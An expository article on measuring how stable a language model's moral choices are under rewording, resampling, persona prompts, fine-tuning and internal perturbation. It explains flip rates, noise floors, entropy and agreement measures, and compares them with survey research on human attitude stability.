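# Measuring the stability of an AI model's values by how much small changes alter its choices

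## How a model's choices are compared with its own earlier choices

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it is given. People now ask such models for moral advice and let them act on their own, so it matters whether the models' answers reflect stable values. One way to test this is to record what a model chooses, change something small, and count how often the choice changes too. Because the researcher compares the model's choices with its own earlier ones, nobody has to decide beforehand which choice is right.

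Researchers usually start with a forced choice that sets one value against another. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models decide which of two patients should receive a donated kidney when the patients differ in traits such as age, health and drinking habits. The baseline choice is the answer a model gives, or gives most often, before anything changes. A perturbation is a change that a researcher makes to see whether the choice changes too. The perturbations in this paper included reordering the cases and giving the model each case without a record of the earlier ones. Researchers then measure the distance between the choices before and after, in this paper as the share of cases in which the model came to prefer a different patient. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, that share ranged from 14% to 36%, depending on the perturbation. Consistently declining to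 choose also counts as a baseline choice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, always opted for a coin toss in two of the cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank.

### Why the method needs no answer key

Most moral questions have no answer key. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that correctness is undefined in moral judgment. If a model's verdict changes with the wording, researchers therefore cannot dismiss the change as error around a known true value. They could compare the model with majority opinion instead, but the score would then measure conformity, and people are divided on contested questions.

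A test of stability can score a model's choices without deciding which choice is right. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) start from the idea that any real set of values yields a rule for reaching a verdict in each situation, and that the verdict should hold as long as nothing morally relevant changes. In one of their scenarios, a model in charge of environmental monitoring at an industrial plant detects a developing leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals spill. The model may intervene or wait, and both choices are defensible. The score depends only on whether the model makes the same decision when nothing but the phrasing differs.

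A score that compares a model only with its own earlier behaviour is a self-referential metric. Such a score can improve while the model's answers get worse, which is easiest to see on a question with a known answer. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a small model ten paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?" The replies included Jupiter, but no reply was given more than twice. They then compressed the model by removing about a third of its parameters and asked again, and six of the ten replies named the sun. On a moral dilemma, where there is no known answer to check against, the same increase in agreement would look like an improvement.

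### How a model arrives at a choice

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. When a question ends with an instruction to reply "A" or "B", the choice depends on the probability of each letter. Many recent models write out their reasoning first, and the probability of each letter then also depends on that reasoning, which is itself drawn at random.

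The $T$ in the formula is the sampling temperature, a setting separate from the model's parameters that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. If a model gives A a probability of 75% and B 25% at $T=1$, the odds of A are three to one. Halving the temperature squares the odds to nine to one, so the model picks A in about 90% of runs. Doubling it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, which lowers the probability of A to 63%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. The model's underlying scores are the same at every temperature, so how often it repeats a choice depends partly on the sampling settings.

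*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) describes two further reasons why an answer can change. Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities, because each depends on all the preceding text, and when two answers are almost equally likely, a slight change can reverse which is more likely. The hardware also adds a little randomness before an answer is drawn, because the chips carry out many rounded calculations in parallel, and small differences in the intermediate results can grow as they pass through the network.

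Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than any of the changes above because it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that turn a prompt into scores. It is a further, much shorter round of training on selected examples, and it makes answers like those in the examples more probable. Developers use it to turn a raw predictor of text into a helpful assistant, and a researcher can use it to push a model away from a choice it made before.

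### Five kinds of change

Researchers perturb models in five main ways, which run roughly from the surface of the prompt to the inside of the network.

- They change the wording or the format. A paraphrase, a swapped order of options, or a request for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it should leave a moral question as it was.
- They change the sampling temperature. Libert and colleagues' appendix records shifts of up to 48 percentage points from this alone. On some current models outsiders cannot try it: AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model card from Amazon's cloud service, requires a temperature of 1.0 or none, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that its restriction on sampling settings carries over from Claude Opus 5.
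- They change the persona or the conversation. A prompt may assign the model a character or a creed, or a long exchange may precede the question. Susceptibility is how far a model's average answers move when it receives different personas or meets the values of others; persona drift is movement away from its usual assistant character as a conversation goes on.
- They fine-tune the model and put the same questions to it again.
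- They disturb it internally. As a model processes a prompt it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, and a researcher can add random noise to these or add a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes behaviour one way.

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) tested the effect of personas by giving twelve models a political questionnaire after assigning them a moral value to uphold, under several role framings. Depending on the framing, between six and ten models crossed from one side of the economic axis to the other when assigned care, compared with between one and three when assigned deontology, the ethics of duty. Because a model that adopts an assigned value is following an instruction, a shift here does not mean quite the same thing as a shift under paraphrase.

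Fine-tuning also affects stability scores. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared three models that different teams had fine-tuned from the same original, Mistral 7B. Zephyr and OpenHermes changed their moral judgments more often than Mistral's own instruction-following version, although fewer of their baseline judgments were close calls.

### Flip rate and other distances

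The commonest distance is the flip rate, the share of choices that differ from the baseline choice after a perturbation. *Framing Matters* (2026) writes it for $N$ cases as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{\,y_{\text{base}} \neq y_{\text{perturbed}}\,\}}{N}$$

where $y$ is the model's answer. The formula is simple and it throws a good deal away. A model that moves from 52% for A to 48% has flipped, if its answer is whichever option is likelier, while one that moves from 95% to 55% has not, though it moved ten times as far. *Framing Matters* therefore also adds up the absolute changes in the probability of each answer, which gives 0.08 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, and treats 0.3 or more as a large shift. In one of its test conditions 38.0% of decisions on moral dilemmas flipped, mostly with a large shift. In another 15.5% flipped, and 12.7 of those points came with a small one.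 With two options, a flip on so small a shift is possible only if the model began within 15 points of an even split, so most of the second group were near-ties that tipped over.

A third distance compares how often the model picks an option before and after the change. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added short cues, written in opposing versions, to three sets of questions. The rate at which models chose a given option moved by an average of 15.0 percentage points in medical triage, 17.7 in a test of social bias and 12.3 in everyday dilemmas. This distance detects shifts that don't change which option the model picks most often, but it requires many runs of each prompt, whereas a flip rate can be calculated with one.

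Sometimes the researcher wants to know how settled a model is before any perturbation. Normalized entropy answers that with a single number between 0 and 1. If a question has $K$ possible answers and the model gives answer $k$ in a share $p_k$ of its runs, then

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when every run gives the same answer and 1 when the runs spread evenly over all the options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 of their dilemmas fifteen times, choosing among five verdicts on who was at fault. The dilemmas were everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The average was 0.043 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. If one run in fifteen differed from the rest on every dilemma, the average would be 0.15, which is about DeepSeek's score. Any such figure has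 to be reported with the number of options, because a 90–10 split scores 0.47 when there are two options and 0.20 when there are five.

### The noise floor

If a model picks A in 90% of runs of an unchanged prompt and B in the other 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The first run can give A and the second B, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, or the first can give B and the second A, with the same probability. A researcher who asks the original question once and a paraphrase once, over many dilemmas of this sort, will therefore find a flip rate of about 18% even if the paraphrase has no effect.

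This is the noise floor, the share of choices that differ when the same prompt simply runs again. For two runs and any number of options it equals

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

and a flip rate means little until somebody has taken it out. With two options there is an exact way to do so. If the model picks A at rate $p$ under the original wording and at rate $q$ under the new one, a run of each will disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtract the average of the two wordings' own noise floors, $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$, and what remains is $(p-q)^2$. The corrected flip rate is the square of the gap between the two rates, and it vanishes when the wording makes no difference.

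Simpler comparisons can mislead if the noise floor and the flip rate count different things. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take the most common verdict in three runs as the baseline and compare it with one run of each altered version. Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. They consider this largely within the noise floor, which ranges from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. However, that floor is the share of dilemmas on which three unaltered runs were not unanimous, which is too high to compare with the flip rate. If a model picks A 90% of the time, three runs would fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a single new run would differ from the most common verdict of three earlier ones only about 12% of the time. Small edits flipped 8.2% of DeepSeek's verdicts, well below its 13.4% floor, which would be very unlikely if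 both figures measured the same disagreement. Some of the 7.5% may well be real sensitivity to wording. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which is above the floor however it is calculated.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between reruns but doesn't eliminate it. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) reran tests in which models have to call software tools. At temperature zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the items still changed result at least once, depending on the model service. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning typically caused 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning them. These tasks have correct answers and no moral content, so the ratio may not hold for dilemmas, but it shows that consistent results across reruns don't guarantee consistent results when prompts are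 reworded.

### Two kinds of reliability, and firmness

Psychologists have long distinguished two kinds of reliability in questionnaires. Test-retest reliability is whether the same questionnaire gives the same result on a second occasion, and parallel-forms reliability is whether two versions written to measure the same thing agree. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Rethink Priorities, applies the same distinction to language models. Sampling stability is agreement between repeated runs of an identical prompt, while perturbation stability is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in ways that should not matter.

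Their experiment shows how the two kinds of stability can differ. A model chooses between an even chance of winning 20 tokens, a play currency, and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. After running each offer fifty times, the researchers estimate the sure payment at which the model is indifferent. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of that estimate, and perturbation stability is the largest gap between estimates from different versions of the prompt. Both are measured in tokens, and a lower figure means a more stable model. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was 0.31 tokens. Showing the eleven offers together instead of one at a time moved the estimate by 1.46 tokens, much more than would be expected from reruns alone.

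Barrie and colleagues, whose interest is in using models to label text for social science, put both kinds on one scale. They treat each run, or each paraphrase, as if it were a separate human coder and compute Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between coders:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance given how common each label is. Correcting for chance is useful in the study of values because random answers can look consistent. A model that chose A at random 90% of the time would agree with itself in 82% of pairs, but its alpha would be zero because its answers don't depend on the dilemma.

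*Brittlebench* (2026) offers another way to keep the sources of variation apart. It splits the total variance of a model's results $y$ over test items $d$ and prompt versions $p$ into three terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}_d\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid d]\big)+\mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbb{E}[y\mid d,p])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d,p}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid d,p)\big]$$

The first term reflects how hard each item is on a test of ability, but on a set of dilemmas it would reflect how the model's leaning differs from one dilemma to the next, which is the part that could express values. The second term is variation from wording, and the last is variation from rerunning, which is seldom negligible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from rerunning a model from the noise due to which questions are in the test, and finds that the rerunning noise is typically larger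 when two models answer the same questions. A ranking of models by flip rate, with one run per dilemma, can depend heavily on chance.

Firmness is something else again. It is how much pressure it takes to change a value-laden choice, and over how wide a range of conditions the choice holds. A paraphrase applies almost no pressure, so a model can be stable under paraphrase and still give way at the first objection. To see firmness one needs perturbations of graded strength. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) sorts its perturbations by strength $s$ and computes a flip rate at each level:

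$$FR(s)=\frac{\#\{i : s_i=s \text{ and } y_i\neq y_i'\}}{\#\{i : s_i=s\}}$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the answers to case $i$ before and after. The result is a curve. Two models might both flip 5% of the time under the gentlest perturbation while one flips 10% and the other 60% under the harshest, and a test that used only the gentlest would rate them equal.

A model may have good reason to change its choice when a morally relevant detail of a case changes, such as one that makes a harm more serious. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were seldom near an even split on its original scenarios but often reversed their choices when a variation brought in emotions or consequences. A flip rate alone would count these reversals against the models. Deciding whether they should count requires a moral judgment about whether the variation gave the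 models a reason to change their choices, and the metric was meant to avoid such judgments.

### A worked example

Libert and colleagues' stability score $S$ combines most of these ideas. They write $K=5$ paraphrases of a scenario, run each $n=100$ times at a temperature of 0.7, and record the rate $\hat p_k$ at which the model takes a given action under each wording. With $\bar p$ as the average of the five rates, the calculation for one version of the scenario is

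$$s^2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{within}}=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\max(0,\;s^2-\sigma^2_{\text{within}}),\qquad S=1-\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{v_{\max}}}$$

The first quantity is the variance between paraphrases. The second is the variance that a finite number of runs would produce even if the wording had no effect, and subtracting it removes the noise floor. Dividing by $v_{\max}$, the largest variance that five rates can have, keeps the score between 0 and 1. This maximum is 0.30, which occurs when the model always acts under three wordings and never under the other two. In the full study, each scenario has five levels of severity, and the ratio under the square root is averaged over them.

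Suppose option A in the chemical-leak scenario is to intervene, and a model picks it at rates of 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.44 under the five wordings. The average is 0.80. The squared deviations add up to 0.164, and dividing by 4 gives a variance between paraphrases of 0.041. Subtracting sampling noise of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016 leaves 0.0394, which is about 13% of the maximum possible variance of 0.30. The square root of that share is about 0.36, so $S$ is about 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

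The fifth wording causes the loss. The first four rates differ by less than chance would predict, and without the fifth the score would be 1. A second model with rates of 0.96, 0.83, 0.70, 0.57 and 0.44 scores 0.63, almost the same, though its choices shift with every rephrasing. A researcher who saw only the two scores could not tell which model reacts to one unusual wording and which reacts to every change, and the first might be fixed by finding the phrase responsible. The individual rates should therefore be reported with the score.

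$S$ also does not measure indecision. A model that intervened in exactly half its runs under every wording would score a perfect 1 because its intervention rate would be the same for every paraphrase, even though any two of its runs would be as likely to conflict as to match. Libert and colleagues therefore measure decisiveness separately, as $D = 1-4\bar p(1-\bar p)$ at a given level of severity. $D$ is 0 for such a model and 1 for one that always makes the same choice.

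People disagree about what a good stability score shows about a model's values. One view is that stability is a sign of firmly held values, because a choice that stays the same through many small changes probably has a solid basis. Another is that models have no values to measure, because their choices flip so often. A third is that stability shows only that the measurement is repeatable, just as a faulty bathroom scale can give the same wrong weight every morning.

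## The view that stability is a sign of firmly held values

Someone who firmly believes that lying is wrong will usually say so however the question is worded, while someone who has never thought about it may change their answer when the wording changes slightly. The first view applies this reasoning to language models. Political scientists and psychologists have tested it on people since the 1960s.

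### Answers without an opinion behind them

The American political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed interviews in which the same people answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if they had all tossed a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would take the same side.

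Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent interview would have been the better guide. The pattern fitted a population split in two, with some people holding a fixed opinion and the rest answering at random. The fit was almost perfect for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, on which fewer than one in five Americans seemed to have a real opinion. Converse called such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

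Random answers can also look stable. If 65% of people repeat their answer and the two-group account is right, then 30% of the population have fixed opinions and 70% answer as if by coin toss, since 30% plus half of 70% is 65%. A quarter of the random group will give the same answer in all three interviews by chance. They make up 17.5% of the population, so more than a third of the people who look perfectly stable have no opinion. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that answers a dilemma three times. Ten identical answers are much better evidence, because a fair coin gives ten matching results only once in 512 tries.

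Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers. Converse replied that the same questions drew much more stable answers from people who had brought up the issue unprompted. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, still attribute the instability to error in single survey questions, and average answers to many questions on the same issue to reduce that error. However, averaging also smooths out real wavering, as Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019). They averaged answers to four economic questions from an American survey and found that some people's scores remained unstable. The correlation between scores in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88 among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four questions, but 0.36 among those who placed the candidates wrongly on all four. Freeder and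 colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many issues.

People's stable opinions may not come from their values. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, compared the opinions of more than 22,000 people with their basic values and their parties' positions. Opinions that matched the party's position usually lasted even when they conflicted with the person's values, while opinions that matched the person's values but not the party's position were relatively unstable. Among people, then, an answer that keeps changing is fairly good evidence that the person has no settled opinion, but a stable answer may come from imitation.

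### What makes an attitude strong

The psychologists Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick edited an influential book on attitude strength in 1995. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) summarises their account, in which strong attitudes last over time, resist persuasion and influence what people think and do. *Attitude strength and consumer behavior* (Siev and Petty, 2026) still uses essentially this definition. Stability is therefore only one part of strength, and somebody may repeat an opinion for ten years only because nobody has ever argued with them.

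In people, the features of a firmly held attitude tend to occur together. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reviews research that found stable attitudes predict behaviour better than unstable ones, partly because an attitude can't guide an action unless it lasts until the time comes to act. This is the best reason to expect that a language model's stable choices will also be firm. The connection still needs to be tested, though, because nobody has shown that these features occur together in a model's choices as they do in a person's attitudes.

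Certainty has a more complicated relation to strength. Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, separate the features that define a strong attitude from those that only predict one, such as certainty. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, a 2008 social psychology paper, proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have and does not always make the attitude stronger. *Attitude Strength: What's New?*, a 2023 review, adds that some persuasion techniques may even work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones.

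Developers already face this problem with the people whose ratings they use to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list four marks of a genuine preference: the person's answer stays the same over time, stays the same under equivalent wordings, predicts what they actually choose, and fits their related attitudes. When they left the most inconsistent raters out of existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency had not simply averaged out. Rerunning and rewording a model's dilemmas tests only the first two marks.

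### Why a small margin makes a choice unstable

For language models, the link between two kinds of instability follows from the way they choose. The margin $m$ is how strongly a model prefers its chosen option to the runner-up, measured as a difference in log-probability at a temperature of 1. With two options, the formula that turns scores into probabilities reduces to

$$P(\text{preferred option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

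where $T$ is the sampling temperature. If $m=2$, the model picks its preferred option in 88% of runs at $T=1$ and in 98% at $T=0.5$. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree about 21% of the time at the higher temperature and 3.5% of the time at the lower one.

If a perturbation shifts the margin by $d$ against the choice, the new margin is $m-d$, so the most likely answer changes only if $d$ is greater than $m$. A shift of 1 overturns a choice with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 2. It still reduces how often the model makes the latter choice at $T=1$, from 88% of runs to 73%.

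Different rewordings will shift the margin $m$ by different amounts, some for the choice and some against it. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of rewordings that flip the top answer is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for two values of $\sigma$.

| Margin $m$ | Runs that give the other answer at $T=1$ | Rewordings that flip the top answer, $\sigma=1$ | Rewordings that flip the top answer, $\sigma=4$ |
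|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| 1 | 27% | 16% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 2% | under 0.01% | 16% |

Within any one column, instability falls as the margin grows. Variation between reruns and flips under rewording should therefore rise and fall together, because both depend on $m$. This is the strongest argument for the first view, because it means that a simple test can replace a more demanding one. It also suggests that reruns could give early warning of a change in values. If harmful fine-tuning gradually shrinks a margin, the model's answers should become more variable before its usual answer changes.

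The last two columns also show the argument's main limit. Two models with a margin of 2 will look identical when a researcher reruns the prompt, yet rewording it will flip one of them about 2% of the time and the other 31%. A researcher can't work out from $m$ how large a shift a paraphrase, a user's objection or a round of fine-tuning will cause, and has to apply each one to find out. Reruns can therefore predict firmness only if models with similar margins also shift by similar amounts under the same pressure.

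Reruns are also poor at measuring large margins, which the firmest choices should have. With a margin of 5, the other answer turns up in 0.7% of runs at $T=1$, so there is about an even chance that a hundred runs will all agree. With a margin of 10, they almost certainly will. A researcher who gets a hundred identical answers therefore can't tell which of the two margins the model has, although the larger one would take twice as large a shift to overturn. Access to the model's log-probabilities solves this problem, but many companies don't provide it.

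### Evidence that margins matter

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the link between a model's confidence and its sensitivity to rewording. It gave three small models common-sense questions with five possible answers, using twelve prompt templates for each question. For each question, it recorded the probability of the model's top answer, averaged over the templates, and a sensitivity score, which is the share of template pairs where the model was right under one template and wrong under the other. A model that answers correctly under eleven templates and wrongly under one has a mismatch in 11 of the 66 pairs, so its score is 0.17. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest sensitivity.

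The margin calculation predicts this result, but these questions have right answers, and the score tracks whether the model is correct instead of which answer it chooses, so a model that gives a different wrong answer under every template counts as perfectly stable. If anything, such cases should weaken the link between stability and confidence, so the scoring probably didn't produce the result. The models are now old and were small even for their time, and findings from common-sense questions may not apply to conflicts between values.

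In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested the role of margins by disturbing a model internally. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, spent twenty rounds discussing three ways of financing universal health care and then reached a decision. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so an undisturbed rerun reproduced the discussion exactly. The researchers chose points where the margin between the top two tokens was small or large and shifted the model's activations there. They counted a trial as a branch if the text departed from the original within the next ten tokens.

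| Test | Branches at low-margin tokens | Branches at high-margin tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |
| Content words only | 136 of 1,260 (10.8%) | 0 of 1,260 |
| Five other policy questions | 542 of 3,640 (14.9%) | 3 of 1,820 (0.2%) |
| Smaller model | 53 of 308 (17.2%) | 0 of 154 |
| Neutral names for the speakers | 56 of 1,092 (5.1%) | 3 of 1,092 (0.3%) |

The replication with content words addresses the worry that high-margin tokens are mostly punctuation, which hardly any disturbance would change. In the main test, branching became more common as the displacement grew. At the largest size, where the displacement vector was as long as the activation vector, 52% of low-margin trials branched and still no high-margin trial did. Displacements in directions that the researchers had calculated would shrink the margin caused a branch in 43.3% of trials, compared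 with 2.5% for displacements of the same size that enlarged it.

High-margin tokens branched much less often partly because a wide gap is harder to close than a narrow one. But if the same disturbance had shifted some margins many times more than others, plenty of high-margin tokens would have branched as well. In this model, the shifts varied too little to cancel out the differences in the margins themselves. The disturbance was applied at a late layer, however, which left the network little further computation in which to amplify it, so an earlier disturbance might have produced more uneven shifts. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai caution that a raw margin is a useful warning sign and not a calibrated distance to the point where the answer changes.

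These margins also apply to individual words in a discussion, and a different word need not lead to a different choice. The researchers let fifteen of the low-margin branches run to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all fifteen, but the members' preferences or the final decision changed in only four, including three where the final decision changed. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning may make the letter of its choice almost certain by the time it writes it. A large margin on that letter can therefore hide an earlier near-tie between words, where the other word would have led to a different choice. To find out how settled the choice is, a researcher has to rerun the reasoning as well.

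### Entropy and agreement on moral scenarios

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to apply these ideas to moral choices. The researchers gave 28 models 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither was, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. They asked about each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options, and sampled several answers to each form at a temperature of 1.

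Their main measure, marginal action entropy, is the uncertainty that remains when one doesn't know which question form the model will receive. If $p_z$ is the model's distribution over actions under form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions over all the forms in the set $Z$, it is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p)$, where $H$ is normalized entropy before the division by $\log K$. With equal weight on each form, this entropy splits exactly into two parts:

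$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z} H(p_z)+\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z} KL(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The sum on the left is the model's average uncertainty within a single wording, which shows up as variation between reruns. The sum on the right measures how far the answers under each wording are from the average, using $KL$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Scherrer and colleagues report 1 minus the sum on the right as question-form consistency.

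Two models can have the same total uncertainty from different sources. Suppose one picks each of two actions half the time under all six forms, while another picks A in 99% of runs under three of the forms and in 1% under the other three. Both have a marginal action entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible with two actions. All of the first model's uncertainty is present within each form, while 92% of the second's comes from differences between forms. A researcher who reran only one form would think the second model highly decided, although a change of form can reverse its choice. Its margin is 4.6 under each form, and a change that reverses the choice shifts the margin by 9.2.

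Scherrer and colleagues consider models of this kind hard to interpret, because the models seem to hold a definite belief under each wording but not across wordings. On the clear-cut scenarios, the researchers found that some models were uncertain because they were sensitive to how the question was worded, while others were uncertain under every form of the question. Variation under sampling and sensitivity to wording can therefore occur separately, as expected if models differ in how far a rewording shifts their margins.

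Still, the overall pattern favours the first view. Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, whereas a model that answered at random would have been equally uncertain in both. Some models also had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with one another especially strongly. Chance quirks of wording are unlikely to explain this agreement, though similar training could.

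Later researchers tested more kinds of small changes and began to require consistency before counting an answer as a belief. Scherrer and colleagues varied the question template and the order of the options, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva also retold whole stories from another point of view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 contested questions five times each, with 200 of the questions drawn from Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief and used marginal action entropy to measure how much its repeated answers varied. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its stance, which left 145.

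With the less stable questions removed, Carro and colleagues checked whether the remaining stances affected anything else. They asked each model which side it would prefer to defend before a judge described as likely to disagree with the model's own stance. The models tended to choose the judge's side. This shows that a model can keep a stance when questions are paraphrased and still set it aside because of another consideration. It doesn't show that the models had changed their stance, since choosing the side the audience favors is a sensible debate tactic. The models were nonetheless more persuasive when they argued for their original stance, even though another model, comparing their arguments in pairs, rated the arguments against it as better in quality.

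## The view that instability shows there are no values to measure

When a person's answers kept changing, Converse concluded that the person had no opinion on that question. Sceptics about model values go further, arguing that a language model has no outlook of its own and contains many characters learned from the text of millions of writers. On this view, the prompt selects one character, and the answer expresses that character's values. If irrelevant wording changes the answer, the new wording has selected a different character, so the answer shows the effect of the prompt rather than what the model values.

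### A prompt that selects a point of view

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) state this view in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* by comparing a model to a particle in quantum mechanics, which can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. They argue that a model is in a "superposition of perspectives" until a prompt induces one of them. A perspective need not belong to a person, since a machine-generated log file has one too. Every prompt induces some perspective, if only through the language it is written in, so there is no neutral prompt that would reveal the model's own values.

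Researchers tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, with questionnaires that score ten personal values, such as power and benevolence, and six cultural ones. Before each question they placed unrelated text, such as a chat about chess or a Wikipedia paragraph on jazz, or they wrote the question as computer code. They repeated each questionnaire fifty times with the answer options in different orders. The topic of the chat and the format of the text each shifted all sixteen scores by more than the reordering would explain, and the music paragraphs shifted thirteen. Many of the shifts were larger than those psychologists have measured in people over eight years of early adulthood. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) also found models less stable than people when the models played characters.

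Small margins could explain these shifts without any change of character. If the prompt selects a character, answers to related questions should change together to match that character's opinions. If small margins are the cause, only the low-margin answers should change, whether or not the resulting answers form a coherent outlook. Average questionnaire scores can't distinguish these patterns.

The sceptical view also implies that a researcher should be able to select a character on purpose. Kovač and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a person who cared greatly about certain values, and those values then scored up to 0.68 higher than the others on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Realistic characters are harder to obtain. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models to answer survey questions as people from fifteen countries would. The models'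 answers were about six times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another, and still almost twice as far when the prompt was optimised on examples of human answers. These results show that a prompt can make a model exaggerate a value, but they are weaker evidence that the model contains whole characters that a prompt can select.

### Answers that depend on the form of the question

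Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four degrees of agreement or disagreement and no neutral option. Of the twelve earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten had instructed the models to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant gave one for about three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model said it could not express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63. Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side is poor evidence of its values. This is an objection to forced choice, not to the idea of a stable response, since a model that declines every time also has a baseline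 choice.

They then forced two models to agree or disagree with each proposition and varied only the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The models' overall positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test in 2020.

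These counts make the models look more erratic than they were, because one dissenting phrasing out of ten is enough for a contradiction. GPT-3.5 did not contradict itself on 39 propositions, and Mistral did not on 48. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. Röttger and colleagues placed the models between a single stable persona and an unlimited superposition, because some opinions stayed the same under every phrasing while others seemed to be drawn from a range. They thought it plausible that future models would be steadier.

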